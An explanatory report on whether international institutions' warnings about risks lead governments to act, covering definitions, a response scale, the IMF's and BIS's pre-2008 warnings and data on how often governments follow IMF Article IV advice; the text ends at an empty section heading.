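# Do international institutions' warnings about technology risks produce action? The record from finance, pandemics, automation and AI

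## What counts as a warning and what counts as action

International institutions watch for dangers that cross borders and warn governments about them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) watches for financial crises and the World Health Organization (WHO) for epidemics, while the United Nations (UN) has issued warnings on subjects from the atmosphere to armed conflict. Several of these bodies now also warn about artificial intelligence. It is hard to tell whether such warnings lead governments to act, partly because people disagree about what counts as a warning and partly because a government that acts after a warning might have acted anyway.

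This report examines eight sets of past warnings, from those issued before the 2008 financial crisis to the WHO's alarm over Covid-19, and then the current warnings about AI. Comparing such different cases requires fixed definitions and some idea of the institutions' powers.

### What the institutions can and cannot do

Most of them can publish, advise and convene. Few can compel.

The IMF, to which nearly every country belongs, lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments and monitors the policies of all its members, which it calls surveillance. It does this mainly through Article IV consultations, which are regular reviews of one country's economy. A team of economists visits the country, normally every year, talks with the government and the central bank, and reports to the IMF's Executive Board, which sends its views to the country's authorities (IMF, *Bilateral surveillance*).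 Members must take part but need not follow the advice, as the Bretton Woods Project (2018), a watchdog group, explains. Under its 2012 surveillance rules, the IMF works by "dialogue and persuasion" and may not require a member to change its policies for the sake of the international monetary system (IMF, 2012).

Lending is the exception, because a government that borrows from the IMF agrees to policy conditions, and the IMF pays out most loans in instalments tied to steps it can verify. If the borrower then cuts its deficit, it is meeting the terms of a loan, so the cut is poor evidence of what advice achieves on its own.

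Sixty-three central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel and use it as a bank, a research centre and a place to talk. The BIS cannot give them orders. It also houses the secretariat of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), which writes the global standards for bank regulation. The BCBS's *Charter* gives the committee's decisions no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into their own law by an agreed date.

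The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy countries that produces studies, statistics and policy standards. Its council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which the OECD describes as a political commitment without legal force. Many of its warnings appear in economic outlooks and research reports, which are neither Decisions nor Recommendations.

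The WHO's International Health Regulations legally bind 196 states (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). States must build up their capacity to detect outbreaks and must report dangerous ones. The regulations also allow the WHO's director-general to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alarm. But the recommendations that accompany an alarm are non-binding technical advice, according to ASIL Insights (2024), a series on international law. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 left this unchanged and gave the WHO no power to enforce the binding duties, as the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has said that whether countries follow the advice "has always been and always will be up to them" (The Sun Malaysia,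 *WHO denies US claims of violating national sovereignty in pandemic rules*).

The UN Security Council can bind member states, a power that the research organisation Security Council Report traces to Articles 24 and 25 of the UN Charter. Resolutions of the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, are recommendations, as E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* explains. The Secretary-General and UN agencies can publicise a danger and bring states together to negotiate a treaty, which binds the states that join it.

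For some financial risks, the European Union uses "act or explain", a middle course between advice and compulsion. Recipients of a recommendation must report what they did about it or justify doing nothing.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Counting how many warnings governments heeded requires a definition of a warning. Researchers at University College London, writing in the Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*, observe that no common definition exists and suggest that perhaps none is needed. Here, a warning is a public or confidential statement by an institution that a harm is likely enough to call for action by someone. A forecast only states what will or may happen. A recommendation names a specific measure and who should take it.

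Forecasts, warnings and recommendations can all appear in the same round of work. Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, quotes from the IMF's 2026 consultations with the United States and China. The report on the United States projected that government debt would reach 140 percent of GDP by 2031, which is a forecast. It also called the country's fiscal path "a growing global stability risk", which is a warning, though the phrase doesn't specify what Washington should do. The Executive Board concluded that China should "scale back unwarranted industrial policy", which is a recommendation that names who should act and, loosely, what they should do.

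Solomon (1995), in *Warnings*, uses a stricter definition, in which a warning is meant both to tell people of a future danger and to advise them how to reduce their exposure to it. That suits product labels, but applied to international institutions it would exclude many statements that people at the time took for warnings. It would also make it impossible to test whether adding a recommendation makes any difference. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, studied warnings about wars and describe a warning more loosely, as a mix in varying proportions of claims about knowledge (what is likely to happen), relevance (why the recipient should care) and action (what to do). A bare forecast makes only the knowledge claim.

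Evidence of danger also differs from a warning about it. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue for separating signs and indications from actual warnings, and the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in southern China shows why. Fernandez de Cordoba Farini, in *Preparedness efforts for health threats*, recounts that health workers there were worried about an unknown illness by mid-December 2002. A report marked top secret went to the provincial health authorities on 27 January 2003, but for three days no official with the authority to open it was available. The public heard nothing from health officials until 11 February, about two months after the first signs. A worrying figure in the annex of an IMF paper therefore counts as a warning here only if the IMF told someone that it called for action.

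Warnings also differ in how much time they leave for a response. In a slow warning, an institution urges governments to spend money or change rules now to prepare for an event that may come in two years or in thirty. An acute alarm concerns something already under way, and a useful response may need to come within days. The IMF draws a related distinction in its surveillance work between risks, which are potential shocks, and vulnerabilities, which are underlying weaknesses that make a shock worse. Slow warnings are mostly about vulnerabilities. A fair test has to allow for the difference in timing, since a government that takes three years to pass a law on vaccine stockpiles may be doing well, while one that takes three weeks to react to a fast-moving epidemic may already be too late.

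### Five levels of response

Governments usually respond to a warning with something between obeying it and ignoring it. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* that a warning's impact should be measured more finely than by whether effective prevention followed. They ask whether policy-makers paid more attention, shifted their attitudes and mobilised for action. The scale below also measures degrees of response, but it relies on publicly recorded evidence. It was devised for this report and is not an established measure.

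Suppose an international body warns a country that criminals could shut down its hospitals' computers, and recommends that every hospital keep an offline copy of its patient records.

| Level of response | What happens in the imaginary country |
|---|---|
| None | The government makes no reply and changes nothing. |
| Acknowledgement | The health minister tells parliament that the threat is serious. |
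| New process or body | The ministry sets up a task force on hospital computer security. |
| Commitment of law or money | Parliament requires offline copies within two years and votes the funds. |
| Measure in force | Hospitals keep the copies, and inspectors check that they work. |

Uptake means action by the addressee that follows the warning and fits it, whether or not the warning caused it. Uptake begins at the third level, because a minister's speech is a response but hardly an action. Even at that level, a task force is weak evidence of uptake, since it can be a way of postponing a decision. The step from the fourth level to the fifth is easy to overlook. A study that stops at the vote in parliament will overstate what happened, because laws can miss their deadlines and budgets can go unspent. Governments also do not always move through the levels in order. In an emergency, a country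 may close a border first and write the law afterwards.

The scale does not show whether the measure worked, since offline copies might prove useless against the attack that comes. It also does not give a single score to a warning addressed to the whole world, because some countries will have a measure in force while others have done nothing.

The IMF calls its influence "traction". The *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review (CSR) public consultation with CSOs* (2025), an IMF questionnaire for civil society organisations, uses the term to cover constructive dialogue with members, public debate, and the extent to which advice influences policy or results in action. The last element implies that the advice had a causal effect, whereas "uptake" leaves causation as a separate question.

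### The attribution problem

If the imaginary parliament passes its law a year after the warning, the international body will be tempted to claim credit, and it may deserve some. But the health ministry might have been drafting the law for years, or criminals might have shut down a hospital in the meantime. Political scientists would call the shutdown a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that moves a known risk up the political agenda. The attribution problem is that it is hard to show a government acted because of a warning and would not have done so otherwise. Nobody can rerun the year without the warning, so each case has to rest on indirect checks, and this report uses the same four throughout.

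Timing is the simplest test of whether a warning led to action, since a law that parliament passed before the warning cannot be its result. The publication date can mislead, though, because officials may have heard the warning earlier. In an Article IV consultation, the IMF's team discusses its concerns with the government before the Board sees a report, so a measure adopted before publication may still be a response to the IMF's advice.

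A citation of the warning in a bill, budget or minister's speech is more direct evidence, because it shows that somebody in government knew of the warning and found it useful. But the warning may not have prompted the action, since ministers like to quote outside authorities in support of what they already wanted to do. The lack of a citation is also inconclusive, because a government may prefer to present a borrowed idea as its own.

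If a measure was planned before the warning, the warning can at most have sped it up or enlarged it. Earlier drafts, election manifestos and spending plans can show whether it was planned by then.

The remaining check is to see what unwarned or less exposed countries did. If a neighbouring country whose hospitals still keep paper records passes much the same law in the same year, something other than the danger described in the warning probably influenced both laws, perhaps a regional agreement or a change in political fashion. This is the most informative check but often the hardest to do, because a worldwide warning leaves no unwarned countries to compare, and a targeted one tends to go to the countries with the worst problem, which had the most reason to act anyway.

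The checks are better at ruling out a warning as a cause than at proving it was one. Even when a case passes all four, we can only judge how likely it is that the warning led to the action.

### Which warnings people remember

Two biases distort any list of famous warnings. The more familiar one is that people remember warnings that came true. After a catastrophe, journalists and official inquiries look for someone who foresaw it, and they usually find someone, but nobody does this for a crisis that never came. This makes institutions look more accurate than they are, because their false alarms are forgotten. It also makes governments look less responsive to warnings than they are, because the list consists mostly of warnings that failed to prevent the harm.

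In hindsight, people can also see warnings that nobody gave. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter in the same book on warnings about war, examined the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the standard example of a disaster that the world was warned about and allowed to happen. It found that most of the sources later writers cite contained no actual warning and were more ambiguous than those writers claim. This finding bears on a wider dispute over whether warnings fail because political will is lacking or because the warnings are poor. To avoid the same mistake, this report relies on the words each institution used at the time.

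Successful warnings face the opposite bias, because prevented harm looks like a false alarm. If the imaginary hospitals all keep offline copies and an attack does little damage, people will ask why the country spent so much on a minor nuisance. An actual false alarm would look the same from outside, so telling the two apart requires evidence about places that prepared less, or a sound understanding of what would have happened without the measure.

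The eight cases were chosen with these biases in mind. They come from finance, health, employment, the environment and computing, and include both slow warnings and an acute alarm. Some carried a legal duty to respond, but most did not. The IMF's regular advice to its members is included because it is routine. It covers a great many recommendations that nobody would remember, so it gives a better idea of the ordinary rate of response than any famous failure can. Because the eight cases are not a random sample, their success rate can't be used to estimate the rate for warnings in general.

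The cases include warnings about the ozone layer and about the year 2000 problem, a fault in computers that stored years as two digits, because governments took costly action on both and the worst of the predicted harm did not arrive. A study of disasters alone would find an unheeded warning behind nearly every one, but could not show whether heeded warnings had been any different. Scientists can measure ozone-depleting chemicals and calculate what would have happened had production continued. Whether the year 2000 repairs averted a disaster or wasted a great deal of money is still disputed, so that case is a useful test of how well anyone can tell prevention from a false alarm.

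## The IMF and the BIS before the 2008 financial crisis

Many people remember the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s, as one that nobody saw coming. House prices in the United States peaked in 2006. By the middle of 2007, American defaults on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) had caused hedge funds and mortgage companies to fail in the United States and Europe. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, banks and investors around the world cut back on lending, and the crisis spread to emerging markets.

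Economists at the BIS and the IMF had described much of the danger years before the crisis. But the IMF did not take up its own chief economist's warning, and a senior US Federal Reserve official publicly rejected it.

### What Borio, White and Rajan warned about

Borio and White (2004), in *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, asked why banking crises had become more common just as central banks were getting inflation under control. The two BIS economists had presented the paper in August 2003 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's conference for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They argued that low inflation could itself allow financial problems to build. Central banks raised interest rates when they expected consumer prices to climb, so rates stayed low while inflation did, and in a deregulated financial system little else limited lending. Loans pushed up property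 and share prices, and the higher prices supported more loans, until the accumulated debt caused the boom to collapse.

They recommended that regulators have banks build up financial cushions during booms and draw on them in bad times, and that central banks be ready to raise interest rates in response to a build-up of debt even when inflation was not a threat. They acknowledged that supervisors felt they lacked adequate tools for judging how risk across the whole system was changing, and that limits on banks might push lending to other firms.

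White later said that the BIS had made the same case for years, in its annual reports and in papers for visiting central bankers, including those from the Federal Reserve. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2025), he recalled that BIS staff were "totally unsurprised" by the events of 2007 and 2008. His recollection may be influenced by hindsight, but the 2003 paper supports his main point. However, the BIS did not say when the crisis would come. In the same interview, White said that the truly big crisis is still to come. Central bankers can't easily plan for a danger that may be one year or twenty years away.

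Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the more specific warning at Jackson Hole in August 2005. His argument in *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005) began with how people in finance were paid. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers earned a largely fixed salary and faced little competition. Reckless lending could cause depositors to panic and withdraw their money, so managers had much to lose from taking risks and little to gain. By 2005, households had moved much of their savings into mutual funds, pension funds and other investment funds, whose managers had a reason to gamble. A good year raised their pay sharply, partly because high returns attracted new customers, while a bad year lowered it by less because existing customers were slow to leave.

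The gambles most attractive to fund managers were ones that customers could not see. Suppose a fund charges $1 million a year for a promise to pay $50 million if a certain company defaults. If the chance of default is 4 percent a year, the fund should expect to pay out an average of $2 million a year, twice what it collects. Yet it has about an 82 percent chance of going five years without a default, during which its accounts show a steady profit and no sign of risk. A manager who collects a bonus every year may be rich before the loss arrives. Rajan called such rare but severe dangers "tail" risks. Credit default swaps are contracts of roughly this kind, and the market for them had grown from about 5 percent of private bank credit in 2001 to over 30 percent in 2004.

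Managers also had a reason to copy each other, since a manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and find another job. When many of them buy the same assets, prices rise above what the assets are worth. Low interest rates made the problem worse, because funds that owed fixed payments had to take bigger risks to earn them.

Rajan worried most about the banks. When Russia's default frightened investors in 1998, they moved money from the markets to the safety of banks, which lent it to companies that could no longer borrow elsewhere. He doubted that banks could do this again. They now packaged mortgages and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation, but they usually kept the slice that took the first losses. They also relied on trading in other markets to protect themselves against losses on their more complicated holdings. In a panic, that trading would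 dry up and nobody could be sure which banks were sound. Banks would then stop lending to one another, and even healthy firms could run out of cash. By mid-2007, banks were struggling to borrow from each other.

He proposed wider supervision, perhaps covering hedge funds, and a rule that might require fund managers to keep around 10 percent of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left. But he said the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" was still small, though greater than before, and called financial markets extremely healthy at the time. His speech was the best warning to come out of the IMF, which posted it on its website, but he was speaking for himself, as were Borio and White.

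### What the IMF told its members

Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) reviewed the IMF's work before the crisis for its Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the IMF's work after the event. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* covers the IMF's global reports, its advice to the countries where the crisis began, and its advice to a selection of others, mainly between 2004 and 2007. The team read internal and published documents, interviewed officials, staff and Board members, and gave most weight to findings on which separate sources agreed. The IMF had plainly not predicted the crisis, so they asked whether it had noticed the weaknesses that led to the crisis and told its members about them.

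The team deliberately used hindsight to draw lessons, not to assign blame. Hindsight makes the risks look easier to spot than they were. White sat on the study's advisory group, so his recollections and the study's conclusions are not wholly independent.

IMF staff had noticed many of the risks. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis* collects examples from the IMF's twice-yearly *Global Financial Stability Report*. In 2004 the report said that the longer asset bubbles lasted, the more disruptive the correction could be. In 2005 it called a shortage of liquidity, meaning ready cash and willing buyers, a major "blind spot". But it rarely estimated how large a problem was or how much damage it could do, and it surrounded such passages with reassurance. The September 2004 edition said it was hard to see where a threat to the whole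 system might come from in the short term. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, IMF staff wrote that a housing slowdown would probably have a limited effect on the financial sector. Most of these passages barely count as warnings under the definition used here, because they did not say that action was needed.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the fund's main public message stayed optimistic up to April 2007, when the fund forecast continued strong growth in its *World Economic Outlook* and judged that risks had fallen. The IMF's confidential briefings largely matched its publications.

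IMF staff praised the United States' light-touch regulation and recommended American and British methods to other advanced economies. They noted that cautious Canadian banks earned less than American ones, and told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more. The IMF's annual review of the US economy did not analyze subprime lending until July 2007, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced.

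Rajan's speech had no effect on the IMF's work programme or its later reports. The explanation the evaluators heard most often was that colleagues thought his scenario unlikely, but some people blamed a dispute over who should lead on financial issues.

The IMF did warn loudly, for years, about a different risk: that foreign investors would suddenly sell their American assets, sending the dollar down and interest rates up. The United States was importing far more than it exported and borrowing abroad to pay the difference. In 2006 and 2007 the IMF brought together China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States for special talks on the problem, a response at the third level of the scale. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety, and interest rates fell to new lows.

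The warning had some basis, since many analysts think foreign money helped inflate the credit boom. But the IMF did not link the two, and its main recommendation was that Washington cut the budget deficit. An internal analysis in 2006 had already found that the US external deficit followed household saving much more closely than the budget. The IMF also considered a second round of talks, on financial sector issues, but dropped the idea because the countries concerned gave it too little support.

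### Why staff who saw the risks did not press them

The evaluators' main explanation was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its shared assumptions. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office described a staff of similarly trained economists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that advanced economies rarely had financial crises. The staff were also somewhat in awe of the Federal Reserve and other large central banks, which had more data and many more specialists. Departments shared little information with each other. In one survey, almost half the respondents from departments that advise individual countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's own financial stability report.

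Fear also discouraged dissent. Several senior staff members said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and many thought it unwise to criticise the governments that own most of the IMF. Staff described heavy pressure from some large economies to change the IMF's messages. The evaluators found no overt pressure from the United States, perhaps because staff were already censoring themselves.

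IMF staff accepted the main finding but disputed the explanation. In their formal response (IMF 2011), they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered the dissenting views but wrongly judged that the much larger body of mainstream evidence outweighed them. They also gave more weight to missing data than the evaluators did. Nobody outside the banks knew enough about their hidden exposures to tell whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it, and supervisors resisted sharing what they knew.

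The IMF's record in poorer countries counts against the claim that missing data was the main obstacle to warnings. Data there was often worse, yet staff raised the alarm more readily. After the crises of the 1990s, the IMF set up a Vulnerability Exercise to find emerging markets at risk. In 2003 and 2004, some senior staff and Board members suggested adding advanced economies, but the IMF left them out. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments. In 2009, staff ran a new version of the exercise on data available in 2006 and found that it would have flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. Because they designed that version after the crash, the result is weaker evidence than it seems, but it also suggests that missing data was not the main obstacle.

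### How the Federal Reserve responded

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, answered Rajan at the conference the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) argued that new financial products made the system sturdier by moving risk to investors who were willing to bear it. He noted that credit had kept flowing between 2001 and 2003, even as share prices plunged and defaults rose. He also noted that Japan, which had kept the bank-centred system Rajan considered safer, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial economy in the previous 15 years. On pay, he argued that employers and sophisticated clients had every reason to prevent reckless bonuses. He expected firms to find ways around any regulation, as they had when a 1993 tax change on executive pay encouraged them to hand out stock options.

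Kohn's reply was serious, and the recent evidence seemed to support it. Its weakness was that it relied on how the financial system had coped from 2001 to 2003, when the heaviest losses were in shares. Rajan had said in his speech that a shock to credit markets might do more harm than an equally large shock to share prices. The two men disagreed about whether the system had already proved its resilience, and nobody could settle that in 2005. Kohn's reply was an acknowledgement at most on the response scale.

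In a 2014 study summarised on the economics website VoxEU, Golub, Kaya and Reay read the transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates and counted how often members mentioned the riskiest new financial products. Mentions were rare from 2004 to 2006 and jumped in 2007, once markets were already in trouble. At a meeting in June 2005, some staff did suggest that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20 percent, and one governor complained of risky lending practices. By the end of the second day, the same governor was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

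A word count can show how much attention a subject received but not what people believed about it, and a committee that sets interest rates is not the obvious place to discuss bank supervision. But the researchers also searched the Federal Reserve's public documents from 1998 to 2008. Only 12 out of 14,253 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had led the Federal Reserve to broker a rescue.

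The researchers doubt that corruption, free-market ideology or a narrow focus on inflation explains much of this. They put more weight on office routines and on the doctrine that central banks should wait for a bubble to burst and then cut interest rates to limit the damage, because central banks can't reliably identify a bubble and may do harm by pricking one. Issing (2024), in *Monetary policy*, quotes two economists who defended this approach at the same 2005 conference. They pointed out that about $8 trillion of wealth had vanished when the bubble in technology shares burst, yet no sizeable bank had failed.

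The committee's meeting routines made it harder to question the doctrine. Members read out prepared remarks in turn, and the discussion centred on a staff forecast from a model that contained little about finance. The staff who supervised banks rarely attended, and members mentioned the supervisors' division eight times in twelve years of meetings.

### Would a louder warning have changed anything?

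Plainer warnings from the IMF probably would not have persuaded the US authorities to act. From 2004 to 2007 the IMF repeatedly asked to carry out a full assessment of the American financial system, which was voluntary at the time, and the authorities refused. The IMF did not publish a warning with a number until April 2008, when it estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. The crisis was well under way by then, but senior officials in some advanced economies criticised the estimate as alarmist.

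Emerging markets provide similar but weaker evidence. The IMF consistently warned several of them about credit booms and heavy foreign borrowing. In its Vulnerability Exercise, using data from September 2007, it rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF loan as having medium or high vulnerabilities, but these countries still ended up needing the loans. The evidence is weaker because the IMF's headline messages to many of them were also too optimistic.

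A central bank that accepted the warnings would still have needed an effective way to respond. Issing, a former member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, reports that almost every study he knows of concludes that tighter monetary policy could not have prevented the crisis and would have done too much damage to growth and jobs. He disagrees, arguing that the studies mostly consider a single sharp rise in interest rates. He thinks a modest early rise, combined with public statements about the danger, might have discouraged the most indebted investors. He also thinks the studies leave out the damage caused by the collapse itself. Issing took part in these debates and sat on the evaluation's advisory group with White, but his point that the studies are too narrow is valid regardless.

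Other countries show that different policies were possible during the boom. Spain already made its banks set aside extra reserves in good years, much as Borio and White recommended, although it later suffered a severe housing crash. Swiss officials welcomed the IMF's concerns about their financial system. In May 2007, IMF staff drew attention to the heavy borrowing of the two largest Swiss banks, which was prescient but left only a few months to act.

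A louder warning would therefore probably not have changed American policy before 2007. The case for a louder warning is stronger in small countries, where IMF advice had less competition. Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's economy in 2003 to almost ten times its size, and in 2007 IMF staff described the country's prospects as "enviable". Iceland did not get a blunt warning in time, so no one can say that it would have ignored one. But as IMF staff argued in 2011, an institution that dwells on every risk will raise more false alarms, and governments will listen to it less.

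### The reforms after the crash

Governments acted quickly after Lehman's collapse. In April 2009, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, turned an existing forum of regulators and finance ministries into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. In December 2010, the Basel Committee published Basel III, which set tougher standards for banks. It raised the minimum amount of shareholders' money that banks must hold against losses and required them to keep enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It also created a countercyclical buffer, an extra amount of shareholders' money that national authorities can require banks to hold when credit is growing too fast and let them use in a downturn.

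That buffer closely resembles what Borio and White had asked for in 2003. In September 2009 the Financial Stability Board also proposed something similar to Rajan's idea about pay, calling for large financial firms to defer 40 to 60 percent of senior executives' bonuses for at least three years. Rajan had in mind fund managers and a smaller share, but he and the Board both wanted to make people wait to see how their bets turned out.

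The timing suggests that the crash, rather than the warnings, led to these reforms. Governments had the proposals for years and adopted them only after an enormous focusing event. Countries that had received quite different advice from the IMF agreed to the same standards together, which also points to a common shock. Some of the ideas were older than the warnings, as Spain's reserves show.

The warnings more plausibly shaped which measures governments chose. Borio and other BIS economists compared designs for the countercyclical buffer in a 2010 working paper, and the Basel Committee's secretariat is based at the BIS. Without the BIS's earlier research, governments would almost certainly still have made banks hold more capital, but they might not have made the requirement rise and fall with the credit cycle. Under the Basel timetable, the buffer first applied to banks in 2016, about 13 years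 after the Jackson Hole talk.

The IMF also changed its own practices. It added advanced economies to the Vulnerability Exercise and made financial assessments compulsory for the 25 most important financial sectors, so the United States could no longer decline one. With the Financial Stability Board, it began an Early Warning Exercise, in which officials brief finance ministers and central bank governors twice a year on unlikely but very damaging events. The briefings are confidential, which should make it easier for officials to speak frankly without frightening markets but also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acts on the warnings. Lamdany and colleagues welcomed these changes cautiously, because the IMF had called for similar steps after earlier crises and had not carried out all of them.

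## How often governments follow the IMF's regular advice

Outside a crisis, most of the IMF's Article IV recommendations are routine, such as broadening the tax base or leaving interest rates alone. The largest count of how often governments follow such advice appears to be in a background paper to the IMF's *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2021), which the fund carries out every few years to assess its monitoring work. The paper covers 2,449 recommendations from 200 reports on 50 countries between 2014 and 2018. Few of them responded to a looming disaster, so the results show how often governments follow routine advice, and they may follow warnings more or less often.

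### How the IMF counted

IMF staff built the database by collecting the recommendations in each of the fund's country reports, then searching later reports and statements to the Executive Board for evidence of what the government had done. They gave each recommendation one of four labels: full implementation, partial implementation, no implementation, or not available. The last label covers advice that later consultations did not follow up, or whose outcome nobody recorded. Staff also noted how the government had first reacted to the advice.

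| What happened to the advice | Share of all advice | Government already planned it | Government agreed, at least in part | Government rejected it | No reaction recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 6% | 45% | 24% | 9% | 23% |
| Partly carried out | 48% | 43% | 29% | 5% | 23% |
| Not carried out | 25% | 14% | 34% | 19% | 33% |
| Not tracked | 21% | 5% | 13% | 3% | 79% |

*The last four columns divide up each row. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Source: IMF, with some categories combined.*

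The IMF's headline figure is that governments fully or partly implemented 54 percent of the advice. This in effect counts untracked advice as not followed. Leaving out the untracked advice raises the figure to 68 percent (54 out of 79). If governments had followed all the untracked advice, the figure would be 75 percent. A recommendation could have dropped out of later reports because the government had dealt with it or because the staff had given up on it, and the database does not show which.

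Most of the total is partial implementation, a loose category. The IMF's budget advice often bundles several tax and spending measures, so a government that adopts one of them may count as having partly complied. On the five-level scale used here, "partly" might mean anything from a new committee to a law in force. Even when untracked advice is excluded, governments fully implement only about 8 percent.

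The IMF regards its figures as a lower bound because some reforms take many years. That is a fair point about a pension reform recommended in 2017, but the figures could also be too high. The IMF was assessing its own influence, largely from reports by its own staff, and both the staff and the governments had reasons to describe a small step as progress.

### Agreement is more common than action

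Governments agree with the IMF's advice more often than they act on it. The IMF measured agreement in about 2,600 country reports from 2000 to 2018, using a language model it had trained to classify passages on the government's views as agreement, partial agreement or disagreement. On average, countries agreed with the advice 75 percent of the time.

The gap between this figure and the 54 percent doesn't show that about a fifth of the advice is accepted and then dropped. The two figures cover different years and countries, and one comes from classifying passages of text while the other comes from counting recommendations.

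The smaller database allows a fairer comparison because it records both the reaction and the outcome for the same piece of advice. Governments usually had not objected to the recommendations they later ignored. They had rejected 19 percent of them, agreed at least in part with 34 percent, and said they already planned another 14 percent.

### Much of the advice was already in the government's plans

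Governments already planned to do more than 40 percent of the advice they went on to carry out, which is the most important finding for the attribution problem. The share was 45 percent for advice they carried out fully, 43 percent for advice they carried out partly and 14 percent for advice they did not carry out.

Combining these percentages shows that governments more often followed advice that matched their existing plans. Among the recommendations that the IMF tracked, governments at least partly carried out about 87 percent of those they already planned and about 59 percent of the rest. Of all 2,449 recommendations, about 23 percent were both planned and followed, and about 31 percent were followed with no record of a plan. Only about 3 percent, or some 80 recommendations, were carried out in full with no record of a prior plan.

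The 31 percent is a better starting point than the 54 percent for judging the IMF's influence, but it isn't an estimate of that influence. It could overstate the influence, because governments may have acted on some of this advice for their own reasons, and in many cases nobody recorded whether they had a plan. It could also understate it, because governments may have planned some measures because the IMF had recommended them the year before. Advice can also help a finance minister defend a planned measure against colleagues who want to drop it. The database has no comparison group of countries that received no advice, so it can't show how often any of this happened.

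In a survey for the same review, about 80 percent of national authorities and 60 percent of the IMF's Executive Directors, who represent member countries on its Board, told the IMF that its recommendations had influenced national policy or debate. Advice can influence debate without changing policy, and officials may be polite to an institution they deal with every year.

High compliance with the IMF's advice on interest rates can overstate its influence, because central banks had already planned around 60 percent of the monetary advice that they fully carried out. In advanced economies, they had planned almost all of it, but that figure comes from only four countries (Canada, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea). The other advanced economies in the sample share a currency and get no separate monetary advice. The IMF often advised central banks to leave policy unchanged, which is easy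 to do. It suggested that it had tended to endorse existing plans and might need more expertise in monetary policy.

Structural reforms, many of which need several ministries to cooperate, show the opposite pattern. Of the structural advice that governments carried out in full, they had already planned only 7 percent. The IMF is most likely to have prompted new action here, but there can't have been many such cases, because governments rarely carried out structural advice in full.

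### Why governments did not act

The IMF attributes inaction mainly to weak administrative capacity, domestic politics and disagreement with the advice. Unexpected shocks also hindered governments. The IMF wanted Poland to phase out special pension schemes and reduced rates of value added tax, but the government acknowledged in 2017 that further reforms would be politically difficult before the 2019 elections. The Dutch government disagreed that it had room in its budget to spend more. The Gambia raised more revenue in 2015 and 2016, as the IMF had urged, until shocks in 2017 set it back. These explanations come mostly from the governments themselves, and "politically difficult" can describe almost any decision not to act.

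The advice may sometimes have added to the political difficulty. The IMF's own evaluators found that staff did not consider how budget cuts that fall mainly on poor households could backfire politically. The Bretton Woods Project, a long-standing critic of the fund, quotes this finding in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance*.

Poor countries agreed with the IMF most often and rich countries least often, but poor countries carried out slightly less of the advice than the others did. The IMF suggests this may reflect their weaker administrations. Governments also agreed more during an IMF loan programme than before or after it, but countries with programmes did not carry out a significantly larger share of their Article IV advice.

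Governments were more likely to agree with the IMF when its report highlighted risks in the public finances, and less likely when it pointed to risks in the financial sector. The IMF doesn't establish why. A finance ministry may welcome a warning about the deficit because it helps the ministry refuse other ministries' requests for money, while a warning about banks implies that the country's supervisors have missed something. The finding is awkward for the IMF, whose worst failure was over financial risk. However, it covers only whether governments agreed with the advice, which is a poor guide to whether they acted on it.

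### Rising debt despite broad agreement

*IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), a later evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found the same gap between agreement and results in budget advice, the kind the IMF gives most often. In its survey, 73 percent of national authorities agreed with the fund's medium-term budget advice fully or more than half the time. That advice was mostly to reduce deficits, but public debt kept rising. In the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose members share a currency, debt rose steadily from 2013 to 2022, while the IMF forecast every year that governments would tighten their budgets.

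Rising debt does not prove that governments ignored the advice. The financial crisis and the pandemic pushed debt up sharply, and in emerging markets falling currencies contributed a great deal. In advanced economies, though, debt rose mainly because governments spent more than they raised, even before interest payments.

Some of the advice was also hard to follow or unconvincing. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined a selection of countries and found that, in about half of them, recent reports gave little or no justification for the size and direction of the budget changes they recommended. Staff often urged poor countries to raise both development spending and tax revenue, without making clear whether the overall budget should get tighter or looser. In the 2021 review, journalists and others who regularly dealt with the IMF had already asked for blunter messages and more specific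 recommendations.

### Whether large shareholders influence what the IMF says

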